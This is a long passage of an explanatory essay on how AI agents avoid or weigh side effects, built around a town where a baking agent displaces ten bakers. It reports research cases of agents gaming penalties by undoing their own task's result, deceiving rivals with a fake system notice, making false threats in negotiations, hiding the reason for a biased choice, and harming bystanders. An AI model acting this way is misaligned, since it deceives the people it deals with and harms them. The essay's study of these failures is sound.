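Relative reachability has the same gap. It penalizes a closed bakery only to the extent that the agent could not get it reopened. If the agent stopped trading, bread would return to its old price and the bakers would presumably come back. With γ at 1, the penalty for closing all ten shops is therefore zero, even if the agent never intends to stop. With γ at 0.99 and a wait of thirty days, the reachability of the town's old state is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, so the agent is penalized for the delay. The penalty is the same whether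 the bakers live on savings for those thirty days or go hungry.

Now suppose that bakers who close sell their ovens and leave town for good. The size of the penalty then depends on how the designer describes the town. If a state is a list of which bakeries are open, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states, and at the start the agent can reach all of them by driving out different combinations of bakers. The first permanent closure puts half of them out of reach, for a deviation of 0.5. The second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001. If a state is the number of open bakeries, there are 11 states and every closure adds 1/11. Under the first description, the penalty gives the agent almost no reason to spare the last bakery, even though residents would probably want to keep that one most.

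Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from people's feedback, because people value some options far more than others. That could fix the problem of the last bakery, but only by telling the agent what people value.

The agent could also avoid the penalty by buying the ten ovens as the bakers leave and keeping them in working order. The original bakers would be no better off, but the agent could reopen every shop with hired staff, so it would have lost no options unless the states record who works there.

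### Taking the bread back

The choice of baseline can also lead to offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effect of its own task to reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a difference from the baseline at every later step. An agent penalized for this difference took the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points and put the vase back on to break.

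The result depended on the deviation measure. With γ below 1, relative reachability led the agent to offset the rescue, because a rescued vase takes a few steps to break and the broken-vase states therefore become slightly harder to reach. When γ was 1 and the measure counted only losses, the agent left the rescued vase alone. It could still break the vase, so it had no lost options to offset.

In the bakery, the same incentive leads to theft. Suppose the agent earns its reward when a customer pays. In the baseline, that customer has a loaf from one of the ten bakers, and the baker has 4 coins. After the sale, the customer has the agent's loaf and the baker has nothing. If the penalty continues for as long as the world differs from the baseline, the agent can reduce it by stealing the loaf back from the customer's kitchen. The customer then buys bread from a baker, which brings the world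 closer to the baseline, while the agent keeps the 2.50 coins.

A better reward function would remove this incentive. Krakovna suggested rewarding every state in which the task remains done, so that an agent earns points for as long as the vase is whole. A baking agent might earn its reward only while customers still have their bread or have eaten it. But tasks have many good consequences, and someone would have to include them all in the reward function. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of an AI that finds a cure for cancer. People then live longer and do things they would not otherwise have done, and an AI that only had to produce the cure might stop anyone from using it. Krakovna agreed that these later benefits are difficult to list and can be hard to separate from side effects.

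### One loaf at a time

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to steal the bread back, because each comparison starts from the present, with the loaf already sold. But it also removes nearly all of the penalty for displacement.

The agent wins the market by selling individual loaves. Before each sale, an inaction rollout compares a simulated future in which the agent sells this loaf and then does nothing more with one in which it does nothing from now on. The agent stops trading in both, so customers go back to the bakers and the bakeries survive. The penalty for each sale is therefore close to zero, although the sales together close ten shops. Only a sale that made a baker leave for good would receive a noticeable penalty.

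*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) criticizes these rollouts for a related reason. An agent that imagines jumping and then doing nothing can't account for its own landing. The paper suggests that the simulation should have the agent continue its current policy instead. If the agent compared continued trading with inaction, it would predict the closures.

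A compromise in Vika's post is to measure impact against inaction but restart the baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. This works for the vase, which the agent rescues once. The baking agent earns a reward for each of its 1,000 daily sales, so its baseline would restart so often that it would behave much like the stepwise baseline.

Measuring impact against a baseline in which the agent never acts does penalize the closures, provided nobody else would have caused them. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, describe an extreme case for the future-tasks reward, in which a second, hostile AI would destroy most of the world if the agent did nothing. Almost no future task would be possible in that baseline, so the agent would get no credit for keeping tasks possible and would pursue its own task without restraint. They did not test this hypothesis,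 but the same problem can arise in the town without a hostile AI. If the shop next door is about to install its own baking agent, the baseline soon contains ten closed bakeries anyway, and the first agent can close them without penalty. This would be normal where many owners are buying such agents.

### Exempting the consequences of the task

Some offsetting is desirable. The agent that opened the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks over the vase. In a more dangerous example from Vika's post, an agent speeds up along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. As with the door, the stepwise baseline gives it no incentive to prevent the delayed effects of its earlier actions, so it doesn't brake. An agent that measured its impact against inaction from the start would stop at the light.

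Lindner and colleagues explain how these cases differ from the vase on the belt. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should undo its effects. The unbroken vase is a consequence of the task, and usually the reason someone set the task, so the agent should leave it intact.

One proposal is to draw this line with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The designer marks the goal and finds the states it causes, called its "children". The baseline should give the agent no incentive to interfere with these states, but the agent may offset other effects of its actions.

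For the bakery, the graph might run from a lit oven to a baked loaf to a sale, which is the goal. The oven, not the sale, causes the smoke in the flat upstairs, so the agent should clear it. The sand in a rival's oven motor comes before the sale, as a means of getting it, so the agent should undo that too. But the sale itself leaves the customer with bread and an extra 1.50 coins, and a baker loses a customer. A bakery that loses enough customers closes. These are all consequences of the goal, so the exemption that stops the agent from stealing the bread back also stops it from doing anything about the bakers.

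The proposal doesn't consider whether effects are good or bad, even though it sorts smoke, sabotage and lost business the way someone who thinks the agent can ignore displacement would want. If the agent bakes with spoiled flour, customers fall ill because they bought the bread and ate it. Their illness is therefore also a consequence of the sale, and the exemption would cover poisoning as well as displacement.

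A designer could reply that the real goal was to sell *wholesome* bread. That is a sensible correction, but the designer is then making the moral judgment by defining the goal, and the causal graph contributes very little. A designer who can add "wholesome" to the goal could also add "without closing the other bakeries", and the graph doesn't determine whether they should.

The proposal also applies only to tasks with a definite goal state. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend it to tasks in which the agent earns reward bit by bit, such as selling bread.

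### Cheap bread is a large change too

The problem with the exemption is one example of a wider objection. A penalty that ignores whether a change is good or bad will discourage both cheap bread and the ruin of the bakers, because both are large changes to the town.

A crude measure in coins illustrates this. Suppose the penalty adds up how much each bystander's daily finances change, in either direction, λ is 1, and the bakers find other work if they close. The agent can charge 2.50 coins a loaf and take the whole market, charge 4 coins and take an eleventh of it, or sell nothing. The scores below are the owner's profit minus the penalty, and in the last column the penalty counts only losses.

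| Plan | Owner's profit | Customers' saving | Bakers' loss | Score, counting all changes | Score, counting losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the whole market | 1,500 | 1,500 | 800 | −800 | 700 |
| Take an eleventh | 273 | 0 | 182 | 91 | 91 |
| Sell nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty on all changes leads the agent to take an eleventh of the market, and all ten bakers stay open. It protects the bakers here mainly because it counts customers' savings from cheaper bread as damage. Those savings make up almost two-thirds of the penalty for a full takeover, and when they are no longer counted, the agent takes the whole market.

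A neutral penalty can also lead an AI to choose the more harmful side effect. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that is switched off. One reaction that makes the product might release a lot of harmless oxygen, while another releases a smaller amount of something toxic. The AI chooses the toxic reaction because it produces less waste. Changing λ doesn't help, because a high value makes the AI shut the plant down, and with a lower one it still prefers the reaction with less waste. They add that if the AI found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air without reducing production, the penalty would discourage that as well.

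Krakovna doubts that a value-neutral measure can be useful, a point she credits to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. A penalty has to be strict enough to prevent disasters and loose enough to allow useful work, but a cure for a common disease may change the world as much as a plague does. Filan used the weather as an example in the AXRP interview. A butterfly's wingbeat might change every storm a year from now, but nobody would call that a side effect. Deliberately steering a hurricane into a city is different, mostly because people care about the city.

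Krakovna did not think this made impact measures pointless. Information about human preferences can enter through how a designer describes states or through the weights on them. Krakovna was unsure whether an agent that has to learn preferences anyway needs a separate impact penalty, but suggested that having one would make the agent's reward easier for people to inspect.

A penalty aimed at a specific harm can work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which damage the work of an absent team. In cases built to tempt the agents, a penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. That is worthwhile if the absent team matters. But the researchers had already decided that the team mattered and that broken code was a harm, whereas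 it is still undecided whether the bakers matter and whether the effect on them is a harm.

### How large should λ be?

Even with a suitable measure, someone has to choose λ. In the coin example with all changes counted, the agent takes the whole market if λ is below about 0.58, takes an eleventh of it if λ is between 0.58 and 1.5, and sells nothing if λ is higher. So a designer who wants the bakeries to stay open has a fairly wide range of values to choose from.

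If only losses count, no value of λ makes the agent choose the modest plan. The agent takes the whole market at any λ below 1.875 and sells nothing at any λ above it, because the modest plan earns the owner only 1.50 coins for each coin the bakers lose, while taking the whole market earns 1.875.

Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues saw this as a way to reduce the risk of an agent that isn't cautious enough. Lindner and colleagues are less confident, because the range of good values may be very narrow, as Armstrong and Levinstein had warned. A designer who lowers λ in fixed steps might skip that range and go from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. The coin example is worse because smaller steps would not help.

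Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ, loosely, as the designer's belief about how far the reward might be wrong. This makes sense for a robot that might break expensive equipment. But the bakery's owner may be quite sure that the reward is right, because they wanted profit and the agent maximizes it. On this reading, the owner should choose a low λ, and someone who objects on the bakers' behalf must first argue that the reward *ought* to include them. The self-adjusting λ of Overman and Bayati doesn't settle this, because someone still has to say whether a closed bakery is a bad outcome.

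### A guard against catastrophe

The best reply is that impact penalties were never meant for fine judgements about bakers. Krakovna described them in the interview as a minimal form of alignment. Human values are complicated, but "don't change too much" may be easier to specify, and it could stop an AI from turning the Earth into paperclips even if the AI does its job badly in other ways. On this view, losing the town some cheap bread may be acceptable in exchange for protection against catastrophe. AUP's 4/3 also looks more sensible, since an agent that controls a town's entire food supply has power its designers might want to limit.

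An impact penalty does more harm when people need a large change. Schimpf and Fluri argue that even a well-aligned AI might have to do something drastic, such as stopping the development of a dangerous rival, and that current penalties don't distinguish this from a disaster. The same could happen on a small scale in the town. If the harvest failed and many families couldn't afford bread at 4 coins, the penalty would hold back an agent that could feed them with cheaper bread.

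## Agents that count other people's interests

An impact penalty penalizes cheaper bread as well as ruined bakers, because both are large changes to the town. Amodei and colleagues' remark about externalities suggests a more direct approach. If avoiding side effects is only a proxy for not harming other people, a designer could instead include those people's interests in the agent's reward.

### Rewarding an agent for what others can do next

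Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, took up that remark and built agents that act on it. In the simplest version, the agent finishes its task and other people then act in the world it leaves behind. The agent collects its ordinary reward along the way, multiplied by a weight α₁. When it finishes, it also receives a bonus:

bonus = γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here s′ is the final state. Each V is a value function like the baking agent's but belongs to somebody else, so V(s′) measures that person's prospects from then on. The agent doesn't know who will come along or what they will want, so it considers several possible value functions and gives each a probability, P(V). The sum is the average of these people's prospects. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own task and to other people's prospects, respectively. If α₂ is 0, the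 agent ignores everyone else.

The first test took place in a small grid modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents each want to build a box, for which they need wood, a hammer and the key to a factory, and there is only one key. An agent loses a point for every step it takes. With the weight α₂ at 0, the first agent leaves with the key, so the second can never build its box. With a small positive weight, the first agent puts the key back on its way out. With larger weights, it leaves the key near the door where the second agent will come in, and also carries extra wood to the factory, losing 12 points. The second agent could do this extra work itself and lose the same number of points or fewer, so the two agents' combined reward is highest at an intermediate weight.

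In another test, both agents act at the same time, and the first agent receives a share of the other's reward at each step instead of a bonus at the end.

| Weight on the other agent | Considerate agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From about 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough. Letting the other agent use the key first loses the first agent 8 points and saves the other 8, so the first agent does that only if it gives the other's reward more weight than its own. A tiny weight is enough for the agent to return the key because it gives up little reward by doing so, as it would by walking around a vase.

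A designer can also give each person a separate weight. In one example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. The agent walks through the garden if the owner's weight is 0 and goes around it if the weight is 1. At a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

Other versions of the bonus use the worst case instead of the average, or count only losses compared with the starting state. When several agents want to play with a doll, the acting agent moves it closer to most of them under the averaging version, but leaves it where it is under the losses-only version because moving it would make things worse for one of them.

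The bonus can backfire if other people's prospects are bad, since the agent can avoid counting them by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward, γ is 1 and the agent has a policy that is certain to finish. A baking agent's task has no natural end, so the version with simultaneous rewards suits it better. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), by Alamdari's group, presents consideration for others as a way to respect the different values of the many people an agent affects.

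### What weight would stop the baking?

Consideration is much more expensive in the town than in the factory. Suppose the agent must either take the whole bread market or stop baking, and the bakers can find no other work. The agent counts its owner's 1,500 coins in full and gives each coin the bakers lose a weight of a. Baking is then worth

1,500 − 2,000a

and the agent stops when a exceeds 0.75. But this leaves out the customers, who save 1,500 coins. If they get the same weight as the bakers, baking is worth

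1,500 + 1,500a − 2,000a = 1,500 − 500a

and the agent stops only when a exceeds 3. So an agent with a weight of 1, which values a stranger's coin exactly as much as its owner's, stops baking if it considers only the bakers and carries on if it considers everyone.

| Whose interests the agent counts | It stops baking when a exceeds |
|---|---|
| Bakers without other work | 0.75 |
| Bakers with other work | 1.875 |
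| Customers, and bakers without other work | 3 |
| Customers, and bakers with other work | No value of a |

The losses-only bonus gives the result in the first row, since it ignores the customers' gain. Another version, which counts only the person who ends up worst off, protects the bakers surprisingly little, because ten ruined bakers weigh no more than one. If nobody in town earns less than the bakers, the agent compares its owner's 1,500 coins with the 200 that a single baker loses, and stops only when a exceeds 7.5.

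The agent could also charge 4 coins a loaf and take an eleventh of the market, which would earn the owner about 273 coins and cost the bakers about 182. An agent that counts only bakers without other work switches to this plan when *a* reaches about 0.68 and keeps to it until *a* reaches 1.5. An agent that also counts customers never chooses this plan, because it saves customers nothing.

If the weight is above 1, every coin that the agent takes from its owner and gives to a baker raises its score. An agent that counts everyone and may give money away keeps selling cheap bread and gives the whole 1,500 profit to the bakers. The bakers are still 500 coins short, and the owner earns nothing. Few owners would run such an agent, so in practice the weight has to stay below 1. With a weight below 1, the agent closes the bakery only if it leaves out the customers or gives them less weight than the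 bakers.

All these sums treat a lost customer as a harm to the baker, which is itself open to dispute.

### Not knowing what others want

The agent also has to estimate how much the bakers would lose. If it thinks they have an even chance of finding other work, their expected loss is 1,400 coins, and an agent that counts only bakers stops when a exceeds about 1.07. If it assumes they won't find any, the threshold is 0.75 again. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn other people's value functions by watching them, by simulation or by crowdsourcing, but they don't attempt it.

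One shortcut is for the agent to imagine itself in the other person's position. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that first learns from its own rewards how good different situations are. It then constructs an imaginary state in which it and its neighbour have swapped places, and learns to maximize

β · (value from its own place) + (1 − β) · (value from the neighbour's place)

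where β is its selfishness. In one experiment, a robot shares a room with a wandering cat, and a collision harms whichever of them is in the worse position. The robot earns a point for each step it survives. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer as a result, because a harmed cat leaves the room and takes the only danger with it. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually managed to survive without harming the cat.

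In the other experiment, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. For each of them, the first battery is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. One of them taking all nine would earn 5.4 points, while a split of five and four would earn them 7.4 in total. The split was most equal when β was 0.5, and the robot took fewer batteries than the human when β was 0.25.

The method assumes that other people want roughly what the agent wants. That is plausible for physical damage, but Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may gain from plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not. A baking agent that imagined itself in a baker's empty shop could notice the lost sales, but because it has no rent to pay or family to feed, its own rewards would not reflect what those losses mean for the baker.

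*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to its goal. The planner has a list of goals that other agents might have, each with a weight that can stand for how likely the goal is or how much it matters. For each plan, it adds up the weights of the goals that others could reach before the plan but not after it, and it picks the plan with the lowest total. This method detects harms that a measure of the agent's own options would miss. For example, if a tall robot puts a tool on a high shelf, it can still use the tool, but shorter agents can't.

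In the paper's main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't cross the oil. The direct route cuts off a beaver from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon from a fountain. The truck can clean as many as three squares, and if it chooses them well, only one of these three goals remains out of reach.

Klassen and colleagues also count blocked *plans*, because an animal may still be able to reach the fountain but not by its planned route. Across ten planning problems, ordinary plans blocked 40 of the 52 plans that other agents might have followed. A planner designed to preserve them blocked 11. Minimizing the number of changed facts was a poor substitute. In one problem it cut the changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Preserving the animals' goals also made planning slower, taking 38 seconds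 compared with half a second for the direct route.

In the town, the result depends on which goals the designer lists. The agent hasn't blocked a baker's goal of earning a living if other work is available, but it has blocked the goal of earning a living by baking. Either way, it blocks the baker's plan of opening the shop and selling bread at 4 coins.

### When help for one person traps another

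Another way to deal with unknown goals is to measure how much influence people have over what happens to them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) applies this to assistants that serve one user in a space shared with other people. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep booking the best meeting rooms, making it harder for the rest of the team to meet.

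Their measure is empowerment:

E = I(A; S)

A is the series of actions that a person takes over the next few steps, S is the state they end up in, and I is mutual information, or how much an observer learns about one by knowing the other. If a person picks at random among four moves, each leading to a different square, their empowerment one step ahead is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the moves, so that choosing either leaves the person standing still, it falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, it is 0, because no move changes where the person ends up.

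Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, once with the trained assistant and once with an assistant that acts at random. If the total is lower with the trained assistant, that assistant has disempowered the bystander. They prove that this happens whenever the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough for the bystander's losses to outweigh any gains elsewhere. So a shared space need not lead to disempowerment, even if it offers many opportunities for it.

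The experiments used 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever either of them reached one. One type of assistant tried to maximize the user's empowerment, while the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither received a reward for the bystander's welfare. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

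| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Helps with user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The most capable assistants did the least damage under one objective and the most under another. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-directed assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. The other assistant assumed in its predictions that the bystander moved at random, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to prevent them.

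Assistants also did harm in less direct ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another never moved a box that had trapped the bystander in a corner, because the user had no reason to go there. An inaction baseline would not penalize that assistant, since the bystander would also have stayed trapped if the assistant had done nothing.

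These percentages are a poor guide to how often disempowerment happens outside such grids. The program that made the layouts placed boxes around the user at the start, and five-by-five grids are crowded. The paper's definition also includes any fall in empowerment, however small. The comparison between objectives is more informative, because the layouts were the same for each objective.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant equally for the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 more layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, and the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize, and that with several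 bystanders the assistant would need to know what actions each of them can take.

Empowerment would probably detect displacement. A baker's choices about prices and opening hours used to affect how much bread they sold, but once the agent has taken the market, none of those choices leads to any sales. AUP would not detect this because it measures only the agent's abilities. But empowerment measures control, not welfare, so it would also drop for a rich baker who had been hoping to retire.

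### What language models give up for others

A language-model agent usually has no explicit weight on other people's interests, but researchers can estimate one by increasing what the agent must give up to help. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) measured how much consideration five models show for others. For one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, they also varied how much the model had to give up to help. The others in these tests are AI models, not people, and it is contested whether AI models have interests that can be harmed.

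In one test, an agent has just enough time on a shared computer to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second agent then arrives and can't run anything unless the first gives up places in the queue. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up places, but it never comforted an agent that was struggling with a proof. Kimi K3 offered comfort more than any other model. Averaged over seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed concern for the other agent 38% of the time, and the other four models did so 27% to 32% of the time.

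In the clearest test of how much other work a model will give up to prevent harm, Claude Opus 4.8 reviews conversations between agents and finds one agent abusing another. The researchers tell it how many other conversations will go unreviewed if it steps in. In the three conversations where this number made a difference, the model always stepped in when the number was below three, and did so less often as it rose towards 200. Cassel and colleagues consider this reasonable, since reviewing the other conversations could do more good than stepping in when the number is high. They caution that the behaviour may come from a general aversion to hostile language rather than concern for the victim.

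*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models a business goal and two options. One option met the goal but harmed a small share of the people involved, and the other harmed nobody but did worse on the goal. In a parallel set of scenarios, only cheap, replaceable property such as furniture was at risk. The models below are now more than a year old.

| Model | Avoided harming people | Met its goal when only objects were at risk |
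|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4 protected furniture almost as reliably as people (last column), so the first score that makes it look the most considerate may reflect general caution more than any weight on human interests. The models' ratings of how harmful each option was broadly matched human ratings, so Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models recognize the harm but give it too little priority. That priority was also easy to change. When the researchers added an instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters", Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided harming people in less than 1% of cases.

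*ManagerBench* includes job displacement among its harms, but its main scores don't show how models treat that harm specifically. The benchmark also gives models no compromise option, such as a slightly higher price that would keep some bakeries open.

One model behaves roughly as if it weighs its goal against the harm. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B compare goals by importance and harms by severity, and used the comparisons to give each goal and each harm a score. They then asked the model to choose between doing a harm and losing a goal. Adding the two scores explained more than half of the variation in choices held back for testing. If the scores simply add, a more important goal makes harm more likely by about the same amount, whatever the harm is.

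But giving weight to others' losses doesn't help if the agent fails to notice them. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where only the screen revealed the danger. General-purpose agents caused harm in 70.9% to 91.6% of tasks without step-by-step reasoning, and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it. When the user's instruction included a sentence describing the hazard, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Proprietary models caused harm far less often, but they also left much of the harmless work undone. The baking agent would have even less information, because the till records its own bakery's sales but not those of the bakery across the street.

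How an agent treats others can also depend on whether its user is involved. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations, some with an AI playing a user who stayed in touch with the agent. Agents with such a user got deals worth 13.7% more on average, but their misconduct towards the other side, such as threatening to turn to buyers who didn't exist, roughly doubled. Misconduct increased even when the user sent only neutral stock messages. It was unrelated to how good a deal the agent got, so it harmed the other side without helping the user.

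### Whose losses, and who reports them

A designer who wants an agent to weigh other people's interests has to decide which people to count. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a single order placed by an agent can change a vendor's books, a manufacturer's cash and a rival's revenue, although none of them agreed to let the agent place it. In the town, the list would include the bakers, the customers and the millers who supplied the old bakeries. The customers are easy to leave off by mistake, because each saves 1.50 coins on a loaf while each baker loses 200 a day, but omitting them is enough on its own to lower the threshold from 3 to 0.75.

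An agent may also favour some people for bad reasons. In one of Cassel and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 shared resources with GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when the researchers labelled GPT-5.5 as Opus 4.8, but with a real copy of Opus 4.8 in only 15% of cases when they labelled the copy as GPT-5.5. It rarely mentioned the label when explaining its choice. Explicit weights would at least make such a preference visible, though a designer could set them unfairly. Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to build an agent that deliberately makes others worse off.

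Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that gains and losses are hard to compare between people, since different people's rewards may be on very different scales. The agent's reward formula does not determine which scale is right. The bakery sums avoid the problem by treating every coin as equally valuable, but a coin is worth more to someone who has few. Suppose instead that equal *percentage* changes in income matter equally, which means measuring welfare by the logarithm of income. If 1,000 customers live on 150 coins a day and each saves 1.50, their gains add up to about 10 units. Ten bakers who fall from 200 coins a day to 120 lose about 5 units in total. If they fall to 20 coins a day, they lose about 23, which is more than twice the customers' gain, although in coins the loss is only a fifth larger than the gain.

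The agent also needs to know how much people lose, but the people who know best have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose it gives the bakers' losses a weight of 0.5, ignores the customers and believes whatever the bakers report. It will stop baking if their claimed losses total more than 3,000 coins a day. Each baker really loses 200, but they can stop the agent by each claiming 301. If the agent listened to customers as well, they could exaggerate how badly they need cheap bread.

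Claude Opus 4.8 mostly kept to its own task when another AI agent expressed moderate distress or none, but nearly always helped when the distress was high. A model that responds this way gives others a reason to sound desperate. In the queue test, one agent that had failed to get a place sent its rival a fake system notice saying that the simulation was over and the rival should cancel its jobs. The targeted agents generally saw through such tricks.

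Li and Shi (2026) argue in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* that an agent dealing with outsiders must stay loyal to the principal it represents, and they test whether it can resist pressure from the other party. With the two defences they tried, agents that gave less away to the other party also refused more of their own principal's legitimate requests.

A baking agent could rely on sales records and tax returns instead of asking the bakers. That would limit exaggeration about income, but records don't show how much a baker cares about continuing to bake.

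## Is losing customers to a better baker a harm?

The calculations for the town so far count each baker's lost income as a harm. But an agent that weighs harms needs a definition of harm, and the most widely accepted one gives odd results if someone else was about to open a cheap bakery anyway.

Under the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. If a baker would have earned 200 coins a day without the agent but now earns 120 in another job, the agent does that baker 80 coins of harm a day. If the baker finds no other work, the harm is 200 coins a day.

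### "Someone else would have done it"

Suppose a rival firm has its own baking agent, ready to open the next morning at the same price. Without the owner's agent, each baker would have earned 200 coins for one more day and then 120 a day. Over a year, the harm to each baker falls from 29,200 coins to 80, even though the agent has done the same things to the same people and only the rival's plans have changed. If both firms open on the same morning, neither harms anyone, because the bakers would have lost their customers to the other firm anyway.

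This is the problem of preemption, in which one cause produces a result just before another cause would have. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss the philosopher Ben Bradley's example of Batman dying of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed Batman, so on the comparative account the heart attack did no harm. Bradley concluded that philosophers should replace the notion of harm with better-behaved ones.

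People also use preemption as an excuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work but points out, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Few people find this convincing, since a hired killer could say the same, but anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

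Glover began with a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the bowls still end up empty. Glover concluded that if a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it.

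The same reasoning applies to selling bread one loaf at a time. No single sale ruins a baker, but 1,000 sales a day cost the bakers 800 coins, so each loaf's share is 0.80 coins. Glover made an exception for sharp thresholds, such as elections, where a vote changes the result only if it is decisive. Closing a bakery also involves a threshold, because a baker who charges 4 coins would do better in the other job after dropping below 60 loaves a day. One particular lost sale therefore makes closing the better choice. The baker's income has no such threshold, since every lost sale takes away 2 coins.

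None of this answers the scientist, whose refusal would leave the total unchanged. A common response is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, but Glover did not think this test helped. A full description of the act must mention that someone else is ready to do it, and then the answer is the same as before. If one ignores what others will do, following the test can lead to disaster, as when a country disarms alone while its enemies stay armed.

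Glover looked instead for differences the scientist might have missed. For example, the scientist could do useful research rather than weapons work, and refusing on principle might make weapons work slightly less respectable. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College lecture notes on the essay, attributes to Glover the view that an action is not wrong if it truly makes no difference. The notes also describe a worry near the end of the essay that people who believed this would use it to rationalize terrible behaviour.

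In the bakery, the difference probably lies in how the rival firm would behave. If it planned to sell at 0.80 coins until the bakers closed and then charge 6, the owner's agent does the town a favour by getting there first. If the rival's plans are only a rumour, the excuse is much weaker. When the chance of its opening is p, each baker's expected loss from the second day onwards is

80 × (1 − p)

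That is 8 coins a day if p is 0.9 and 72 if p is 0.1. An agent that earns its reward by selling bread has an incentive to overestimate p. Politicians use the same excuse for selling weapons to oppressive regimes, but *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020) argues that such sales often leave the victims worse off than they would have been otherwise.

### Measuring harm against a default

Two groups of AI researchers have tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to use. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A strong drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive, so survival rates alone don't show that the strong drug does more harm. The mild drug kills nobody, but the strong drug harms one patient in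 ten, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered without treatment.

Their measure compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action:

harm = E[max(U(default) − U(actual), 0)]

U is the person's welfare, and E is the average over what might have happened under the default. The measure ignores cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default, so one patient's good luck cannot offset another's death. An agent can maximize welfare minus λ times the harm. Since welfare already includes each loss once, a unit of harm counts 1 + λ times as much as a unit of benefit.

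Richens and colleagues define harm to one person, but a designer could add it up across the town. If the default is that the agent doesn't bake, its baking gains the owner and customers 3,000 coins a day and costs the other bakers 800. The agent stops baking only if it weighs harm more than 3.75 times as heavily as benefit. If the other bakers can find no other work, the threshold falls to 1.5.

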